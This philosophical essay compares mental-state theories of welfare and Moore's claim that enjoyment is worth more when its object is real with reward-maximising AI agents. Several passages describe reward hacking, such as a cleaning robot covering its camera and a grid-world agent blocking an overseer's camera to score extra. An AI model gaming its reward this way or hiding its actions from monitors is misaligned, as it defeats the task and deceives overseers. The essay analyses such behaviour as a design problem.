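# Self-delusion and the reality requirement, from Moore's theory of value to reward-maximising agents

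## Happiness, reward and the gap between how things are and how they seem

Philosophers use "welfare", or "well-being", for how well a life goes for the person who lives it. In artificial intelligence, "reward" is the number that a certain kind of learning program is designed to maximise. Welfare and reward share a difficulty. If either depends only on how things seem, and not on how they are, then changing the appearance is enough to raise it.

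Suppose a man is happy largely because of his friends, but they secretly despise him. He never finds out, and every dinner and phone call feels to him exactly as it would if they were fond of him. Hawkins (2015), in *Well-Being*, lists this man among the stock examples in the philosophy of welfare, alongside the deceived spouse and the woman who dies wrongly believing that her great project succeeded. Now suppose the designers of an office-cleaning robot reward it when its camera shows no mess. The robot covers the lens and collects full reward in a filthy office. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses a fictional office robot of this kind, one that disables its own vision, to explain how a reward can go wrong.

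In both cases, the score depends on how things appear. If the man's welfare depends on how his life feels to him, it is as high as it would be with real friends. The robot's reward is likewise as high as it would be in a spotless office. But other people arranged the man's illusion, and he believes something false. The robot arranged its own illusion and need not be mistaken about anything, since it may have an accurate record of the dirt on the floor.

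### Four theories of welfare

Most philosophers still follow Derek Parfit's 1984 division of theories of well-being into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories. Some writers add life satisfaction as a fourth kind.

Hedonists hold that welfare consists in pleasure, and ill-being in pain. In the simplest version, a pleasure adds more to a person's welfare the more intense it is and the longer it lasts. *Reviving Hedonism* (Fanciullo, 2020) sets out this version and then amends it. "Pleasure" here includes pride at a daughter's graduation as well as the enjoyment of a warm bath.

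The life satisfaction theory holds that a person's welfare is their overall judgement of how their life is going. Survey researchers ask people for this judgement on a scale from 0 to 10, and Plant (2025), in *Can I get a little less life satisfaction, please?*, describes it as the leading measure of welfare in social science and policy. The judgement can differ from how much pleasure a person feels, since someone who feels bad most days can still judge their life worthwhile.

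Desire theorists hold that people do well to the extent that they get what they want. In this theory, a desire is satisfied if and only if the thing desired comes about. As Hawkins stresses, the person need not feel satisfied or even know that it happened. Many desire theorists count only the desires that a person would have with full information.

Objective list theorists hold that some things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. *Well-Being*, a book chapter from Cambridge University Press, offers this list as plausible: autonomous living, deep personal relationships, understanding, aesthetic enrichment, accomplishment, enjoyment and health.

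Hedonism and the life satisfaction theory are mental-state theories, on which how well a life goes depends only on the person's states of mind. Desire theories and objective list theories, in their usual forms, are not. Plant quotes the philosopher Dan Haybron for the contrast: life satisfaction "is an attitude", while preference satisfaction "is a state of the world". On either mental-state theory, the man with false friends does exactly as well as a man with true ones. On a desire theory he does worse if he wants actual friends and not just the feeling of having them. On an objective list that includes friendship, he does worse whatever he wants.

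These theories can overlap. Even on a desire theory, the welfare of a person who wanted only certain feelings would depend on states of mind alone, and an objective list could have pleasure as its only entry. Plant also argues that the life satisfaction theory is a kind of desire theory. None of this changes how the theories treat the case of the false friends. A favourable judgement of one's life is still a state of mind, and it can rest on false beliefs.

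### Good for someone, and good

Welfare is one kind of value among several. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good *for* the painting. Similarly, honesty may always be good, but a particular honest act may be bad for the person who performs it if they lose their job as a result.

The distinction between what is good and what is good for someone matters because G. E. Moore, who gave the best-known statement of a reality condition on happiness, rejected the idea of "good for". In the chapter *Hedonism* of *Principia Ethica*, Moore (1903) argued that the goodness of a pleasure cannot belong to me, even if the pleasure does. If it is good that I have the pleasure, then it is good absolutely, and everybody else has as much reason as I do to aim at my having it. Moore used this argument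 against egoism, the view that each person ought to pursue only their own happiness. If goodness cannot be private, the egoist has to say that each person's happiness is the sole good, which is a contradiction.

Many philosophers find this argument unconvincing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Moore assumes what he sets out to prove, that plain "good" is enough to express every judgement of value. Thomas Hurka revived Moore's challenge in 2021, and Eden Lin replied in 2025.

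Moore's claim that enjoyment is worth much more when its object is real is therefore about how good a state of affairs is, not directly about how well anyone's life goes for them. Someone could accept it and still hold that the man with false friends is doing very well, and that his illusion makes the world worse without making him worse off. Deriving a claim about welfare from Moore's claim requires a further premise.

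### The reinforcement-learning loop

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The program (or the robot it controls) is the agent, and everything it interacts with is the environment. *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Daswani and Leike, 2015) describes the interaction as a cycle. At each step t, the agent chooses an action aₜ, and the environment returns an observation oₜ, such as a camera image, and a reward rₜ, which is a single number. The record of these steps, a₁o₁r₁a₂o₂r₂…, is the history.

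A policy is a rule that picks the next action for every possible history. The agent's task is to find a policy that brings in as much reward as possible over time. An endless sum of rewards could be infinite, so researchers shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. The agent then maximises

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10 when γ = 0.9 but only 2 when γ = 0.5, so a low γ makes the agent short-sighted.

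The value function gives the expected discounted reward from following a policy after a given history. Daswani and Leike distinguish the true value, which only someone who knew the environment could calculate, from the agent's own estimate of it. The true value is a correct expectation of the rewards the agent will *receive*, so it is high for the robot with the covered lens, and the robot is right if it estimates it as high.

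A utility function is more general. It can be any rule that assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent's utility function is the discounted sum of its rewards.

In the formalism, the agent receives the reward from outside, along with the observation. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, treat whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. This includes a robot's motors and sensors, and also the computation of the reward, even when it happens inside the robot's body. They write that the reward defines the task facing the agent and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily".

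That is a convention for setting up a problem, and it may not hold for a physical machine. "Arbitrarily" is also a weaker word than it looks, because an agent that can't change something arbitrarily may still be able to change it. Actions affect the environment, so a robot can reach a camera that is part of it. Amodei and colleagues point out that even something as abstract as the score in a board game has to be computed somewhere, by a sensor or a set of transistors, and an agent with a wide enough range of actions could interfere with it. Researchers call this interference wireheading. The delusion box is a formal device for studying a closely related problem, in which the agent rewrites its observations.

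Reward is one more input to the agent. Even if it comes from a reliable instrument, the agent receives only the reading, so reward is part of how things seem to the agent.

### The world, the appearance and the score

Write S for the state of the world and X for the appearance, meaning whatever the world presents to a subject or an agent. For a person, X is the stream of experience. For a reinforcement-learning agent it is the observations and the rewards. (Textbooks often use S for what the agent perceives; here it always stands for the world itself.)

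The world, S, produces the appearance, X. In the office, S includes the dirt on the floor and the cover on the lens, and both affect the image. Strictly speaking, then, nobody can change the appearance without changing some part of the world. The robot changes the cover but leaves the dirt, which is what the score was supposed to measure.

A score u(X) depends only on how things seem, X, while a score u(S, X) can also depend on how things are, S. Mental-state theories of welfare have the form u(X), and so does an agent's total reward. In *Deceived Businessman*, Weijers (2017) describes two lives, taken from the philosopher Shelly Kagan, that show the difference. Two businessmen die believing that they had loving wives, adoring children, thriving firms and the respect of their towns. One was right, and the other was wrong about all of it. Their experiences were identical, so X is the same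 in both lives and only S differs. Any score u(X) is therefore equal for the two lives.

There is more than one way to include S. Hawkins separates two ideas that the usual examples combine. One is that certain events matter for a person's welfare whether or not the person knows of them. The other is that it matters to *know* how one's life stands. To distinguish them, Hawkins compares four lives, in which a desire is satisfied or frustrated and the person does or does not know it. The table below applies this comparison to the man and his friends, treating ignorance as false belief, and adds a third column for scores based only on appearance.

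| The man's situation | Events matter (S alone) | Knowledge matters (S and X agree) | Appearance matters (X alone) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends are real, and he knows it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Friends are false, and he knows it | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Friends are false, but he thinks them real | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Friends are real, but he thinks them false | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The three scores are the same only for the first life. The third life, from the opening example, is scored lower on both measures that involve S, on one because he has no friends and on the other because he is wrong about that. A reality condition is any clause that makes the value of a state of mind, or an agent's score, depend on whether its object is real. It can be a bonus, a discount or a strict requirement.

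An agent's history, however, includes its actions as well as its inputs, so a rule that scores whole histories could in principle penalise the robot for covering the lens. Amodei and colleagues note that there is always some reward function over actions and observations that is equivalent to the true objective, but it often involves complicated long-term dependencies and is then prohibitively hard to use. In practice, designers settle for a measure like "how much mess is in the picture".

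### Observed and intended reward

The observed reward is the number the agent receives, and the intended reward is the number it would receive if the reward tracked what its designers want. Some arithmetic shows how much the two can differ.

Suppose the office has four messes, all in view. At each step the robot can either clean up one mess or cover the lens, and it then receives −1 for every mess in the camera image. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9. A robot that cleans receives −3, then −2, then −1, then 0 from there on, for a discounted total of −3 − 1.8 − 0.81 = −5.61. A robot that covers the lens at once receives 0 at every step, for a total of 0. The intended reward counts the messes on the floor. It is also −5.61 for the robot that cleans, but the robot that covers the lens gets −4 at every step, for a discounted total of −40. Covering the lens therefore earns more observed reward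 but much less intended reward, and a more capable learner would only find that policy sooner.

This gap can also open without a falsified reading. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse and colleagues (2022) describe a household robot with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen to clean. Each room is truly worth 1, but the robot's reward counts only the attic. Cleaning the attic scores 1 under both rewards, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 under the robot's reward and 2 under the true one. In this setting, Skalse and colleagues call a pair of reward functions hackable when there are two sets of rooms that the functions rank in strictly opposite order. The robot's observations are accurate and it tampers with nothing, but its reward depends on S in the wrong way.

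A small simulated world in *MONA* (2025) lies somewhere between the two robots. An agent on a grid, typically four squares by four, pushes boxes into a hole monitored by a camera, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. The observed reward is +1 for every box. The designers want exactly one box in the hole, so their "ideal reward", which the agent never sees, is +1 for the first box and −1 for each one after it. Ignoring a small penalty for each step, an agent with two boxes that pushes one in on camera scores 1 on both measures. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box and then pushes both in scores 2 on the observed reward and 0 on the ideal one. Blocking the camera gives the overseer a false picture of what is in the hole, but the agent's own reward still counts the boxes accurately.

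The textbook survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats such gaps as an everyday practical problem, as when a robot learns to trigger a sensor without doing the task. A policy optimises the reward as implemented, even if the designer intended something else, so the survey recommends logging real measures of the task separately from the training reward. This is easy in a grid world, because the researchers wrote it and can read its state directly. In an office, someone has to go and look, and they too see only how things appear. There, Amodei and colleagues' robot can cover a mess with something opaque, or hide when people are around so that they cannot tell it about new messes.

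## Why a measure of welfare that self-deception can raise is a problem

Anna is unhappy because she has fallen out with an old friend. She could mend the friendship, which would take an apology and several awkward conversations. Or she could convince herself that nothing is wrong by dwelling on the friend's polite messages and ignoring the cold ones. If her welfare depends only on how her life seems to her, deceiving herself may do her as much good as mending the friendship, with less effort.

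Cases like Anna's give rise to an argument against mental-state theories of welfare. It has four premises:

1. How well a person's life goes depends only on appearance, that is, on how things seem to that person.
2. A person can improve the appearance by changing their beliefs or senses and leaving the rest of the world as it is.
3. A maximiser (anyone or anything that always picks the action with the highest score) takes the cheapest route to a high score.
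4. A life improved only in this way is not the best life.

So either premise 1 is false, or the measure it describes should not guide a maximiser.

The first half of this conclusion doesn't need premise 3. If the measure ranks Anna's deluded life above the life in which she mends the friendship, and the deluded life is not better, then the measure is wrong whether or not anyone acts on it. Premise 3 matters to people who accept premise 1 as an account of welfare but also care about other things, which a maximiser of welfare alone would sacrifice.

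Suppose that mending the friendship raises Anna's score by 5 but involves a loss of 3, and that believing it mended also raises her score by 5 but involves a loss of only 1. If losses and gains are in the same units, mending leaves her 2 points better off and deluding herself leaves her 4 points better off. In general, the deluding act has the best result when its gain minus its loss is greater than the real act's, and greater than the zero she gets by doing nothing. A less convincing delusion that raised her score by only 3.5 would still leave her 2.5 points better off, compared with 2 for mending. Mending has the better result only if the delusion's gain is below 3.

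Delusion also takes away Anna's reason to mend the friendship later. Once she believes all is well, a real reconciliation would add nothing to her score and would still take 3 units of effort. If she had several broken friendships and only 3 units of effort, she could gain 5 by mending one or 15 by deluding herself about three.

### Which theories are vulnerable

Hedonism is vulnerable to self-deception because pleasures are what *The Elements of Well-Being* calls "introspectively discernible", meaning that a person can detect them by looking inward. Nobody can detect a friend's hidden coldness that way. If Anna's delusion feels just like a reconciliation, it contains just as much pleasure. The life satisfaction theory is also vulnerable, since Anna can come to judge her life more favourably while her life stays the same.

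Desire theories differ on whether falsely believing that a desire is satisfied can make a person better off. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, compares two theories that differ only in which preferences they count. Preference-Hedonism counts only a person's preferences about features of their life that they can detect by introspection, while the Success Theory counts all of a person's preferences about their own life. Suppose that I strongly want other people not to deceive me, and I falsely believe that they don't. On Preference-Hedonism, this belief makes my life go better even though it is false. On the Success Theory, I am worse off because other people are deceiving me.

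Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, defends Subjective Desire Satisfactionism, a desire theory on which self-deception can raise welfare. On this theory, when a person wants something for its own sake and believes at the same time that they have it, they gain welfare equal to the strength of the desire. If they believe that they don't have it, they lose the same amount. If Anna's desire to be on good terms with her friend has a strength of 2.5, then going from believing that they are on bad terms to believing that they are on good terms takes her from −2.5 to +2.5, which is the gain of 5 in the example.

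Most desire theorists hold that people benefit when their desires are in fact satisfied, whereas Heathwood holds that they benefit when they believe their desires are satisfied. Heathwood's reason comes from a case in which Parfit imagines meeting a sick stranger, wanting the stranger to recover, and never hearing of them again. If the stranger recovers, the desire is satisfied, but it seems absurd that Parfit's life has gone better. Requiring the person to be aware of the satisfaction removes the absurdity. Heathwood then drops the requirement that the belief be true, and accepts that it is good for people to expect, all their lives, the music they want at their fiftieth birthday party, and to think that others will treat their corpse as they wish, whatever actually happens. Heathwood also argues that pleasure is wanting something for its own sake and believing that one has it, so the best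 desire theory and the best form of hedonism are the same theory.

A desire theory that requires actual satisfaction is not vulnerable to delusion. Anna wants a friend, and believing that she has one does not give her one. Deluding herself therefore gains her nothing and leaves her 1 point worse off, while mending the friendship still leaves her 2 points better off. She can see this before she acts, because she knows that only one of the two plans ends with the friendship mended. If she also wants peace of mind, the delusion may give her some of that.

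Such theories have a different weakness. Parfit imagines an injection that makes you wake up every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. You have ample supplies, and neither the desire nor the drug is pleasant or painful. If welfare is the sum of satisfied desires, the addiction makes your life go much better, even though you would rather not be an addict. You have no false beliefs, and you do get what you want each morning. The sum goes up because the drug has given you desires that are easy to satisfy. Parfit concludes that a desire theory should count only "global" preferences, which are about one's life as a whole or some large part of it.

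### The deceived businessman

Anna's delusion might break down, and that alone could explain why it seems a poor choice. A fair test of premise 4 needs an illusion that never fails, like that of Kagan's deceived businessman. He dies without learning the truth, so it never disappoints him. If his life is still worse than his undeceived counterpart's, something other than experience made it worse.

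If somebody told him the truth an hour before he died, it would be much more natural for him to conclude that he had never been doing as well as he thought than that he had been doing very well until then.

Weijers argues that the case is nevertheless a bad test. The deception is so large that readers may not accept that the experiences are identical, because they suspect that an unloving wife's hugs would be less tender. The two lives are also equally happy, so choosing the undeceived life adds truth without any loss of happiness. Weijers calls this the freebie problem. A reader might be 95 per cent sure that only experience matters, but think that truth would be worth 10 points if it mattered at all. Truth then has an expected value of 0.5 points for this reader, which is enough to make the undeceived life the sensible choice. But the same reader should choose the deceived life if it were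 happier by a single point. Preferring the undeceived businessman's life therefore shows only that one gives truth some chance of mattering.

Weijers proposes a case in which Jenny and Fred are atheists, and Jenny loves their conversations about the arguments against religion. Fred secretly converts, and hides it so well that Jenny dies without suspecting anything. His new faith makes him a more attentive husband, so she is happier than if he had remained an atheist. It is far less obvious that the deceived Jenny has the worse life. But this example is flawed too, because Fred's extra attention is real. People who prefer the deceived Jenny's life may be responding to a better marriage as well as to her greater happiness.

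Ordinary usage doesn't clearly favour premise 4 either. Kneer and Haybron (2024), in *Happiness and well-being*, tested how laypeople apply terms such as "happy", "doing well" and "good life" to people whose inner state and outer circumstances varied. Inner state affected their use of every term far more than outer circumstances did. This leaves room for the businessman's circumstances to make some difference, but philosophers who appeal to what everyone thinks about him can't assume that everyone thinks it strongly.

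Kagan's writings suggest another reply to the argument. A footnote in *The Limits of Well-Being* (Kagan 1992) raises the possibility that being well-off is different from having a life that goes well. Kagan remarks that it is much more plausible that a person consists only of facts about their body and mind than that the person's life does. *Me and My Life* (Kagan 1994) argues that philosophers have confused being well-off with having a life that goes well. If the two are distinct, the businessman may have been well-off while his life went badly. Premise 1 would then be true of the man and premise 4 true of his life, and the first half of the argument's conclusion would no longer follow. The second half would still hold, since anyone who cares how lives go has reason not to hand them over to an agent that maximises how well-off people are. Hedonists usually respond more directly, by rejecting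 premise 4 as a claim about welfare.

### Whether self-deception pays

Other people created and maintained the businessman's illusion, but Anna has to do both for herself. Premise 2 assumes that she can, and that she will be happier for it. Some psychologists have thought that most people deceive themselves in this way all the time.

In two articles, published in 1988 and 1994, Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown argued that most people have mild positive illusions. These people rate themselves too highly, overestimate their control over events and expect too much of the future. Taylor and Brown held that they are happier, more caring and more productive than people who see themselves accurately, and called the capacity for such illusions "a valuable human resource to be nurtured and promoted".

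Badhwar (2008), in *Is Realism Really Bad for You?*, finds the evidence weak. Much of it consists of surveys in which most students rate themselves above most other students. Suppose that 60 per cent of people believe they are better than 60 per cent of people. Forty per cent of the population can be right about this, so only 20 per cent has to be wrong. The true share could be higher, but the surveys alone don't show that most people are deluded.

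Testing the claim that illusion makes people happier than realism requires a group of realists for comparison. Taylor and Brown's realists were depressed people, who supposedly saw themselves accurately. By 1994 Taylor and Brown acknowledged studies in which depressed people were biased against themselves. If those studies are right, the comparison shows only the undisputed point that flattering illusions are more pleasant than unflattering ones.

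Badhwar also distrusts the subjects' reports of their own happiness, because people who exaggerate their achievements may exaggerate their happiness too. This objection works only on some theories of welfare. For a hedonist, an inflated report is a measurement error, but on the life satisfaction theory, sincerely judging one's life too favourably raises one's welfare.

There are few figures in this dispute, and the ones Badhwar gives are small. In 1992, Taylor and several colleagues surveyed gay men at risk of AIDS, asking whether they agreed with statements such as that their immune systems could fight the virus better than other gay men's. On a scale from 1 to 5, men with HIV averaged 1.94 and men without it averaged 1.72. Badhwar points out that both groups disagreed with the statements on average, so the men with HIV were at most a little less pessimistic. The gap of 0.22 measures the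 difference in how far the two groups held these beliefs and doesn't estimate how much happier the beliefs made anyone.

By contrast, Badhwar reports that later research by Randall Colvin, Jack Block and David Funder found that people with inflated views of themselves had poor social skills and were psychologically maladjusted. This was true both five years before and five years after the researchers assessed their self-image.

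Van Leeuwen (2009), in *Self-Deception Won't Make You Happy*, accepts that flattering self-views and good moods go together, but suggests that the mood causes the self-view. If believing oneself clever or successful produced happiness, we would expect few people who know they are clever and successful to be unhappy, but many are.

Van Leeuwen also distinguishes self-deception from the mere tendency to think well of oneself. A man who assumes he is a good cook, without ever having considered the question, has no evidence to suppress. Self-deceivers already have evidence against what they want to believe, so they have to keep avoiding it. Van Leeuwen expects this to cause prolonged low-grade anxiety, the kind people describe as something "eating away" at them.

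False beliefs also lead to bad choices. A father who has convinced himself that his ordinary son is gifted at mathematics may push the boy into a class that is too hard, or fail to get him the help he needs. Defenders of self-deception can't easily avoid this problem by reserving it for situations that nobody can change, because self-deceivers have damaged their own ability to tell which situations those are. The father can't change his son's native talent, but he could help with much else if he paid attention to how the boy was doing.

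These considerations all lower the value of Anna's delusion. It was ahead by 4 points to 2, so hidden losses of more than 2 points would reverse the result. The risk of discovery might be enough. Let q be the probability that the delusion lasts. Suppose that if it fails, Anna loses the 5 points she had gained and another 5 through disappointment. The delusion is then worth 5q − 5(1 − q) − 1, which exceeds 2 only if q is greater than 0.8. Her friend doesn't return her calls, so q is unlikely to be that high.

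Neither critic rules out that self-deception sometimes benefits people. Van Leeuwen concedes that nobody has measured whether an unwelcome truth hurts more than the effort of ignoring it, and defends honesty only as the better general policy. Badhwar goes further and accepts that ignorance or even illusion is sometimes better, as for a parent who might gain nothing but unbearable grief from learning the brutal circumstances of an only child's death.

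The critics give most people good reason not to try what Anna is considering, but they don't successfully defend premise 1. Their evidence concerns how delusion harms creatures like us, who store inconvenient memories and live among people who contradict us. A drug that quietened doubt, or friends willing to play along, would reduce that harm, and the measure would again rank the deluded life higher. The businessman's case involves none of these harms, so facts about ordinary self-deception can't settle it.

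Parfit considers the same kind of defence when he discusses bizarre preferences, such as a man's wish to spend his life counting blades of grass. Supporters of a theory that gives the wrong answer about an imagined case might reply that "in the actual cases, it would not go astray". Parfit thinks this reply is inadequate, because anyone who admits that the answer is wrong has already abandoned the theory for that case. Van Leeuwen and Badhwar avoid the difficulty by making reality part of what they mean by happiness. Van Leeuwen uses "choiceworthy happiness" for good feelings together with genuine goods such as friends, and "Matrix happiness", after the film, for good feelings without those goods. A mental-state theorist can't adopt that distinction without giving up premise 1.

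### A standard for lives and a method for choosing

Premise 3 is about maximisers, but people who accept a theory of welfare need not try to maximise welfare as the theory defines it. They can accept the theory as a criterion of what is good, which is a standard for ranking lives, without using it as a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing what to do. They may do better by the criterion as a result.

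Suppose Anna will face ten painful truths. In five cases, believing a pleasant falsehood would leave her 2 points happier than honesty would. In the other five, it would leave her 6 points less happy. If she can't tell the cases apart and deludes herself every time, she gains 10 points and loses 30. Even a strict hedonist should advise her to be honest with herself as a rule, rather than recalculate each time. Van Leeuwen makes a similar point about policies. A three-year-old might once do something useful with a sharp knife, but that is no reason to give sharp knives to three-year-olds.

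This is a good reply on behalf of people, but it relies on Anna being unable to tell the cases apart. If she could, she would do best to delude herself in only the five where it helps her, and she would end up 10 points better off than if she were always honest. The better a maximiser predicts the results of its actions, the less it gains from following a rule of honesty.

The reply is weaker still when somebody builds a system to maximise the criterion. Anna's scruples, habits and affections don't come from any theory of welfare, and they may keep her honest even when a calculation would favour self-deception. A ministry whose only aim was to raise the nation's average life satisfaction would have reason to get people to judge their lives more favourably, instead of improving those lives, if that was cheaper. In reinforcement learning, designers express the criterion as a reward, and learning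 favours whatever behaviour brings in more of it, such as the office robot covering the lens.

Such a robot may act from habit rather than calculate its reward each time. But training strengthens the habits that earn more reward, so the criterion shapes the robot's behaviour even if it plays no part in individual choices. Engineers could prevent the robot from touching its lens, but if darkness hides the mess from the camera, it would still earn more by switching off the lights than by cleaning. Learning can reinforce only behaviour that the robot has tried or can predict, which protects the engineers for a time. A robot that has never covered its lens, and cannot work out what would happen if it did, will go on cleaning the floor.

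## Moore's condition that the object of enjoyment be real

Someone who is sure that the deceived businessman had the worse life may still be unsure why. His wife did not love him, which is one loss, and his false belief that she did may be another. In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore argues that such a mistake counts separately. He holds that an enjoyment is worth much more when its object is real and the person believes it is real, and that this adds more value than the object's existence has by itself.

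Moore agrees with mental-state theorists up to a point. He thinks the most valuable things we know of are states of consciousness, roughly the pleasures of human company and the enjoyment of beautiful things. He considers the value of beauty that nobody is aware of negligible by comparison. Moore then asks what a state of consciousness has to contain to be this valuable.

### Awareness, emotion and two kinds of mistake

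One necessary part of valuable enjoyment is an emotion that fits the object. A man may see a painting's beautiful qualities, and know that they are beautiful, yet feel nothing. We think less highly of his state of mind than we would if the painting moved him.

The other part is awareness of the object's beautiful qualities, which Moore calls cognition. He asks what value the emotion that suits Beethoven's Fifth Symphony would have if the person feeling it were not aware of a single note. A listener who heard every note but none of the melodies or harmonies would still miss what is beautiful in the symphony, whatever he felt.

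For Moore, aesthetic enjoyment combines awareness of an object's beautiful qualities with a fitting emotion, and neither is worth much without the other. The emotion alone has little or no value, and when someone feels it towards something ugly, the whole state of mind can be thoroughly bad.

People can go wrong in two ways when they see beauty, or any fine quality, where there is none. They make an error of judgement when they credit a thing with fine qualities it doesn't have, and an error of taste when they admire qualities that are not fine. A man whose friends secretly despise him makes an error of judgement if he loves them for their kindness, because kindness is worth loving but they aren't kind. If he saw their cruelty clearly and loved them for it, he would be making an error of taste. Moore thinks most real cases involve some of each.

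For Moore, admiring ugliness has no value beyond whatever the emotion has by itself, and it is usually a considerable evil. An error of judgement, by contrast, leaves both valuable parts of the state of mind in place. The man with false friends is thinking of a fine quality and responds to it with the right emotion, so his state of mind is still what Moore calls "a great positive good".

### True belief, imagination and false belief

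The man with false friends also believes that the kindness exists. To find out what this belief does to the value of his state, Moore compares three cases in which the awareness and the emotion are the same:

1. The person believes that the object exists, and it does. Examples are the enjoyment of nature and affection for actual people.
2. The person imagines the object without believing or disbelieving in it, as when we enjoy a painted landscape. The object may or may not happen to exist.
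3. The person believes that the object exists, and it doesn't. Moore's main example is misdirected affection. Another may be the love of God, if there is no God.

Moore considers all three wholes great goods. The best includes a true belief in the object, and is much better than the one in which the object is only imagined. The one that includes a false belief is the least good.

Moore supports this ranking with judgements he expects readers to share. We think the world would be better if equally beautiful real objects replaced the best representational paintings. We think it unfortunate when someone loves a person for qualities the person lacks. And if there is no Kingdom of Heaven, it seems better to enjoy the idea as poetry than to believe in it.

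These judgements support the top of the ranking better than the bottom. Moore attributes the judgement about Heaven only to people with "a strong respect for truth". Moore also compares a happy madman, convinced that the world is ideal, with a poet who merely imagines an ideal world. Most people, Moore writes, would feel "some hesitation" in preferring the madman's condition, which is much weaker than judging the poet's condition to be better.

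### Wholes worth more than their parts

Moore explains the value of true belief by a general principle from the first chapter of *Principia Ethica*, that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts. He calls such a whole an organic unity. His example is consciousness of a beautiful object. A beautiful object that nobody sees has little value. Consciousness occurs whenever we are aware of anything, and some of these states have hardly any value. Yet consciousness of a beautiful object is very valuable, much more so than the sum of these two small values.

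Moore insists that belonging to such a whole does not change a part's value, even if the part has no value on its own. Crediting each part with the value of the whole would be like concluding that each of two stones is two because together they are two.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) expresses the principle as a sum, a + b + c. For beauty, a is the value that the admiring contemplation would have without the object, b is the value of the object's existence, and c is the extra value that arises when the two come together in the right way. Moore calls c the value of the whole "as a whole" and the total its value "on the whole".

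Moore gives no figures, but invented ones can illustrate the sum. Suppose contemplating a landscape is worth 10 and the landscape's existence is worth 1. Suppose also that a true belief that the landscape exists adds 20, while a false one subtracts 4.

| Case | Contemplation | Object's existence | Effect of belief | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes in a real landscape | 10 | 1 | +20 | 31 |
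| Imagines a landscape that happens to exist | 10 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| Imagines a landscape that doesn't exist | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Believes in an unreal landscape | 10 | 0 | −4 | 6 |

The two people who only imagine a landscape have equally good states of mind. The totals differ by 1 because one of the two worlds also contains a beautiful landscape.

True belief adds 20 here, even though Moore thinks it has little or no value by itself. It adds this much only when both of the other parts are present. A bored tourist who knows that the mountains in front of him are real gains very little from knowing it.

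This arithmetic allows contemplating a modest real object to be worth more than contemplating a magnificent unreal one, which Moore regards as one of the doctrine's main consequences. If contemplating a perfect garden is worth 25, someone who merely imagines the garden has a state of that value, and someone who wrongly believes it exists has a state worth 21. Both are worth less than the 31 for the ordinary landscape. Similarly, Moore says, God may be a more perfect object than any human being, but the love of God may be worth less than human love if God does not exist.

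Moore claims only that reality *may* make up for inferior beauty, and with these figures it sometimes doesn't. An imaginary garden beats the real one if contemplating it is worth more than 31, and a garden that someone falsely believes in beats the real one if contemplating it is worth more than 35. Moore doesn't specify whether the effect of belief is a fixed amount or grows with the value of the contemplation. If false belief subtracted 40 per cent instead of 4 points, contemplating the falsely believed-in garden would have to be worth more than about 52.

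The Stanford entry also describes the condition slightly differently from Moore. In the entry, the extra value arises when the beautiful object exists and causes the contemplation, whereas Moore requires a true belief in the object. Usually both conditions are met together, but a woman who enjoys a view of real mountains while taking them for a projection on a screen meets only the entry's. The mountains cause her enjoyment, but she doesn't believe they exist. She also doesn't fit any of Moore's three cases, because the people in the second case have no opinion about whether the object exists, and she thinks it does not.

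### One person in an unreal universe

Our preference for true belief could be misleading, because true belief has two other advantages. The first is that it is useful, since people act on what they believe and false beliefs lead to disappointment or worse. Moore concedes that this is the main reason most knowledge matters. The second is that the object may be good in its own right. An admirable friend is a great good whether or not anybody admires them, so a world in which the friend exists contains a good that the world of the illusion lacks.

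Moore removes the first advantage by imagining an illusion that never ends. One person spends eternity enjoying the most beautiful scenery and the most admirable company imaginable, and all of it is unreal. His beliefs never let him down, and there is nobody else for his mistakes to harm. Moore judges that a universe containing only this person would be greatly inferior to one in which everything he believes in existed. (Robert Nozick's experience machine, from 1974, turns a similar illusion into a choice that the reader has to make.)

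Moore compares whole universes because, as he explains in *Ethics* (1912), one thing is intrinsically better than another only if it would be better for the first to exist quite alone than for the second to exist quite alone. This keeps anything outside the comparison, such as a useful effect, from influencing the answer.

The eternal illusion does not remove the second advantage, because the real universe still contains the scenery and all those admirable people. If their existence is worth 30, the real universe is worth 10 + 30 + 20 = 60 and the deluded one is worth 6. More than half of the difference of 54 comes from the real universe containing more good things.

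Moore therefore adds a control case in which a person imagines beautiful objects without believing in them, although the objects do exist. With the figures just used, this universe is worth 10 + 30 = 40, compared with 60 when the person also believes in the objects. Moore is certain that the state of the person who merely imagines is less valuable, and the objects can't explain the difference because they are the same in both universes.

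However, the control case compares a true belief with no belief, so it does not isolate the effect of the belief's *truth*. The result would be the same if any belief, true or false, added 20. The person with the unreal landscape would then have a state worth 30 instead of 6, almost as good as the real thing at 31. We need Moore's other judgement, that the illusion is *greatly* inferior, to rule this out. That judgement is easiest to interpret when the object is scenery, because the existence of scenery is worth too little to account for a large difference.

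Hurka's *Moore in the Middle* (2003) raises the same question about truth and mere belief, using examples that involve pain. Moore held that compassion for pain we know to be real is better than compassion for King Lear's, but this could be because we don't believe Lear's pain is real. Suppose a man takes pleasure in what he believes is a rape victim's pain, but the scene is staged. His pleasure seems no less evil, so the truth of his belief makes no difference in this example. Hurka nevertheless allows that Moore may be right about admiration for good things that we know to exist. The staged scene weakens any general rule that truth increases the value or disvalue of an attitude, but Moore's claim about enjoyment doesn't depend on such a rule.

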